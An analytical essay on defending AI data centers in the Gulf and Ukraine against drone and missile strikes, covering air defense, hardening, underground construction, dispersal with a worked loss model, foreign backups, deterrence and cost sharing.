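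Companies can add their own defenses. Stokel-Walker, writing in Scientific American, describes combinations of radars, cameras and radio sensors that detect approaching drones. Stopping the drones is harder because aviation law usually forbids companies from jamming them or shooting them down without official permission, and jamming the control signal doesn't work on a drone that flies without a radio link.

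Jesse Marks, a consultant on the region, argues that data centers are no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than the refineries and desalination plants that Gulf states have long defended (Jones, 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). He wants governments to extend those defenses to data centers. This would probably cost less than a separate system for each campus, but data centers would compete with refineries and desalination plants for interceptors.

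### Hardening and burial

Hardening limits the damage from a drone that gets past the air defenses. Operators can put screens around generators and ventilation units, hang nets to catch drones, and build with blast-resistant concrete. Nets and jammers are among the cheaper options, according to EnterpriseAM. But Oleksandr Olshansky, president of the Ukrainian hosting company MiroHost, told Scientific American that no fire-suppression system can cope with a direct hit from a bomb, missile or drone.

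A company can go further and build underground. Larry Hall, who owns a bunker company in Kansas, told Jones that a new data center in a nuclear-hardened bunker costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice as much as one above ground. He expects building one to take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three for an ordinary data center. Maintenance and expansion are also harder underground.

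The building accounts for a fairly small part of an AI data center's cost. Construction averaged about $10.7 million per megawatt in 2025, excluding chips, servers and supporting power infrastructure, according to PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026). At that rate, construction would account for $10.7 billion of the perhaps $50 billion total cost of a one-gigawatt data center. If building underground doubled the construction cost, the total would rise by about 21%. The delay could be a bigger problem than the added cost, because a developer that waits an extra year for compute may fall behind its rivals.

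Burial can't fully protect a data center, because its heat has to be released above ground and its power and fiber come in from outside. Damage to this equipment could interrupt service for some time, though the operator would still have its chips and data. Keeping spare parts nearby, as security analysts suggested to EnterpriseAM, would shorten repairs. Spare transformers and pumps make more sense than spare AI chips, which are expensive and lose value quickly.

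### The UAE's new plan

Spreading data centers out limits how much a single attack can destroy. The UAE will probably replace its planned 5-gigawatt campus with a network of data centers around the country, according to four people cited in a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times. Officials are considering building some of them underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. Sources also described plans for drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, and backup power and cooling.

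The plan is not final. Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a decision, or how the changes would affect costs and schedules. G42, which leads the project, said work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review.

The first phase, Stargate UAE, is close to an air base that hosts American troops. The base may bring better air defenses to the area, but Iran has attacked it during the war, and a drone or missile aimed at it could miss and hit the campus.

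Warner (2026) reports in *UAE infrastructure moves underground* that Dubai's planned new airport may also be partly underground.

Dispersing data centers is expensive because every site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling, as The National points out. Air defenses also have to cover more places. But The National suggests that the UAE could advertise the added protection to customers.

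### An illustrative attack

Dispersing computing across several sites could limit losses, because even strong defenses are likely to let at least one drone through in a large attack. If an attacker sends 20 drones at one site and the defenders stop each with 90% probability, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. At 94.4%, the UAE's reported interception rate for drones early in the war, the chance is still about 68%.

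The next example compares one 1-gigawatt site with five 0.2-gigawatt sites. It assumes that a gigawatt costs $50 billion, the top of Soliman's range, and that a single drone destroys any site it reaches. The attacker can split its 20 drones evenly among the five sites or send them all at one.

| Case | Chance of losing each site attacked | Expected loss | Chance of losing the whole gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
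| One site, 20 drones | 88% | $43.9 billion | 88% |
| Five sites, 4 drones at each | 34% | $17.2 billion | 0.5% |
| Five sites, all 20 drones at one | 88% | $8.8 billion | 0% |

Dispersal cuts the expected loss by about 61% if the attacker spreads the drones and by 80% if it concentrates them, so spreading them does more damage. The chance of losing at least one site is 88% in all three cases, so dispersal doesn't make a successful attack any less likely.

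The result depends most on the assumption that one drone destroys a whole site. If each drone that gets through instead destroys $1 billion of equipment, and on average two of the 20 get through, the expected loss is $2 billion whether the owner has one site or five. Dispersal then reduces the expected loss only if damage spreads beyond the point of impact, as it did in the fire at Amazon's first UAE site. But a single drone is very unlikely to destroy a gigawatt campus with many separate buildings, so the table probably overstates the benefit of dispersal.

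Dividing the air defenses among five sites could also make each site easier to hit. If the defenders stopped only 80% of the drones at each site, an attack spread evenly across all five would cause an average loss of $29.5 billion. The share of drones stopped would have to fall to about 59% before the five sites together lost as much as the single site.

Dispersal also costs money even if nobody attacks. Suppose five sites cost $10 billion more than one. If an attacker would spread its drones across them, dispersal saves an average of $26.7 billion per attack, so it is worth the extra cost only if the chance of such an attack over the life of the sites is above about 37%.

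The model leaves out repeated attacks, lost business and the possibility that defenders run out of interceptors. Drones that arrive together can also overwhelm a defense that would have stopped them one at a time. All of these would raise losses, but some would do so for both designs, so they don't clearly favor either.

### Copies in another country

Redundancy protects a service and its data even if the data center is destroyed. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that keeping copies in different regions is the cheapest way to protect data.

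MiroHost had prepared in this way before a Russian attack destroyed its Kyiv site in September 2026. It had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. All three belong to NATO, so Russia could not have attacked the backup sites without risking a much larger war. Only about one customer in 20 was affected by the Kyiv attack. In RBC-Ukraine's *На п'ятий рік війни влаштовувати паніку пізно* (2026), an interview the day after the strike, Olshansky said about 150 of MiroHost's 20,000–25,000 customers had not moved or duplicated their systems, or had been unable to switch to their copies.

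The protection was expensive. Olshansky told Scientific American that MiroHost had in effect doubled its available computing capacity to prepare for an attack. The internet analyst Doug Madory says many cloud customers don't pay for copies in other regions because of the cost and technical work.

Another hosting company, ITLDC, lost the use of a Kyiv data center on September 23. Its customers' virtual servers are programs that behave like separate computers, so engineers could recreate them on other hardware. ITLDC loaded backups at other European data centers and redirected internet traffic there. By September 25 it had restored about 70% of the current virtual servers that use NVMe, a fast type of flash storage. By September 28 every virtual server on its current platform was running again, according to ITLDC's *UA2.IEV*.

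ITLDC supplied replacements at other sites for customers who had rented a particular physical machine. Where it was safe to enter the damaged building, the company also helped them recover data from the old disks. A backup in the same building would have helped after an ordinary server failure, but not after this attack. Olshansky also recommends keeping at least one copy disconnected from any network, according to 24 Kanal's *Український бізнес попередили про головний ризик зараз*, a Ukrainian news report.

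### What cannot easily move

An AI developer can copy a model abroad about as easily as MiroHost could copy a customer's website, but it would need a second set of chips to run the copy. A 1-gigawatt campus would hold roughly 500,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, at about two kilowatts per chip. A spare campus would cost another $30–50 billion, and few companies would leave that many scarce chips idle in case of a war. After an attack, the developer would have to take chips from its other work or wait for new ones.

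Spreading a training run over several smaller sites is also difficult, because the chips exchange results after every step. Suppose two sites must exchange 140 gigabytes, the size of the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier, over a link that carries 400 gigabits per second. The transfer takes 2.8 seconds. If each step takes five seconds to compute and the chips must wait for the transfer, training takes 56% longer. Developers can reduce the delay by adding fiber, computing during the transfer, or exchanging results less often, but all of these make the system more complicated.

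The UAE's proposed network would therefore be better suited to running models than to training the largest ones. Each 200-megawatt site could still hold about 100,000 GB300s, enough to train a large model without using the other sites.

Even when data is easy to copy, the law may require every copy to stay in the country. Gulf rules that keep sensitive data inside national borders protect governments' control over it, but they can leave every copy within range of the same enemy.

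One solution is a digital embassy, a data center abroad where the host country agrees to let the data's home country keep legal control of it. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are exploring the idea, according to Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026). G42 is also building data centers in Africa, Asia, Europe and the United States that could hold copies of Emirati systems.

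Marks suggests that contracts should let operators move critical AI systems to allied countries within minutes of a disruption. This could work for running a model if the operator has already reserved chips and copied the data. A contract alone would not provide either. A government that waits for an attack before relaxing its data laws may also act too late.

### Deterrence

A government can also try to prevent attacks by threatening to retaliate. Rough proposed in 2025 that Washington set clear thresholds for answering attacks on cloud infrastructure, including when to use force. Such a threat could protect every American data center abroad and would require few resources unless someone tested it. But a precise threshold might encourage attacks just below it.

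Threats have not deterred attacks well in the wars of 2026. The United States was already at war with Iran and had little left to threaten it with over a data center, and Ukraine's retaliation against Yandex did not end Russia's attacks. Deterrence might work better in peacetime, when an attacker has more to lose, but the 2026 strikes are poor evidence of whether it would.

Air defenses and backups can also discourage attacks by reducing what an attacker expects to gain. They don't depend on anyone believing a promise to go to war, and they remain useful if deterrence fails.

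### Does an American data center attract attacks?

Some argue that hosting American companies makes a country safer because Washington will defend its own citizens, companies and chips. In CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, Joseph Farsakh writes that Gulf governments have long expected their ties with the United States to bring protection. He reports that some of their advisers now wonder whether those ties made their countries targets instead.

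The main example is the UAE, which has closer security ties with Israel than most of its neighbors do. According to Breaking Defense, it received an estimated 48% of the missiles and drones that Iran launched in the war's first two weeks. Farsakh says Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait kept more distance and suffered less.

Geography could explain much of the difference. The UAE is about 60 miles from Iran at the closest point, and Iran had many short-range missiles that could not reach Israel. The defense analyst David Des Roches considers this one reason for the heavy attacks. Soliman argues instead that Iran wanted to damage Dubai's reputation as a safe center for global business.

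Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for making investment in data centers a test of loyalty and then using them for military purposes. The article also says that Amazon's infrastructure in the region processed American targeting data, but there is no public proof that this work was done in the Gulf. If it was, Iran would have had a much stronger reason to attack the buildings involved.

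Iran would almost certainly have attacked the UAE even if the country had no data centers, since it hit many other targets there. The data centers probably had more influence on which buildings Iran chose. Similarly, the United States sent air defenses to a region where it already had troops, allies and an interest in oil, so that deployment is weak evidence that it would go to war for a data center.

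Stargate UAE is ambiguous evidence too. Iran may have spared it so far because it feared the American response, or because it saw little value in destroying an unfinished site.

Location also matters in wars between great powers. Vogt and Kollars, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argue that the United States and China can protect most of their data centers from all but the most aggressive attacks by keeping them at home. A campus abroad lacks that protection. Washington could promise to treat an attack on the campus like an attack on American soil, but it might then have to fight a war it would rather avoid.

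### Who should pay

In 2025, Matt Pottinger proposed that American companies pay $3 billion a year toward defending their Gulf data centers. He noted that the United States had spent $6 billion over two years defending its interests in the region from Iran's allies, according to Parkiet. The companies' payment would equal the average annual cost of that defense, although the spending also protected ships and troops.

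The charge would reduce returns less if more companies shared it. If it fell entirely on a 1-gigawatt campus that cost $50 billion, it would take 6% of the investment each year, reducing a 10% return to 4%. If it were spread over 5 gigawatts and $250 billion of investment, it would take 1.2% each year.

The best argument for charging the companies is that they choose where to build. If taxpayers cover the defense, a Gulf campus looks cheaper than it is, and a company may choose it over a safer site with more expensive power. But the US government encouraged these projects for its own strategic reasons, so it is reasonable for taxpayers to pay part of the cost.

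The host country has a strong reason to pay for air defense, because the same interceptors protect its cities and oil facilities. It also has legal duties to protect civilians. The UAE already buys many of its own interceptors. But a smaller or poorer host might not be able to afford them, and would then depend on the United States.

Owners and customers already bear some of the cost. Amazon's March credits to customers cost it an estimated $150 million, according to Forbes Hrvatska's *Nakon vojnih ciljeva, oni su sljedeći na meti*. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) reports that Joe Dominguez, who runs the American power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion data center that a $5,000 drone could destroy. His comparison exaggerates the problem, since a Shahed drone costs at least four times as much and one drone would rarely destroy a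 site that size. But an owner that can't insure against war has to compare the full expected loss with the price of protection.

A sensible split of the costs would have owners pay for hardening and backups, which they control, and governments pay for most of the air defense, which protects everyone nearby. If a campus needs interceptors that the host country would not otherwise buy, its owners should pay for those too. Otherwise they have little reason to consider the cost of defense when they choose a site.
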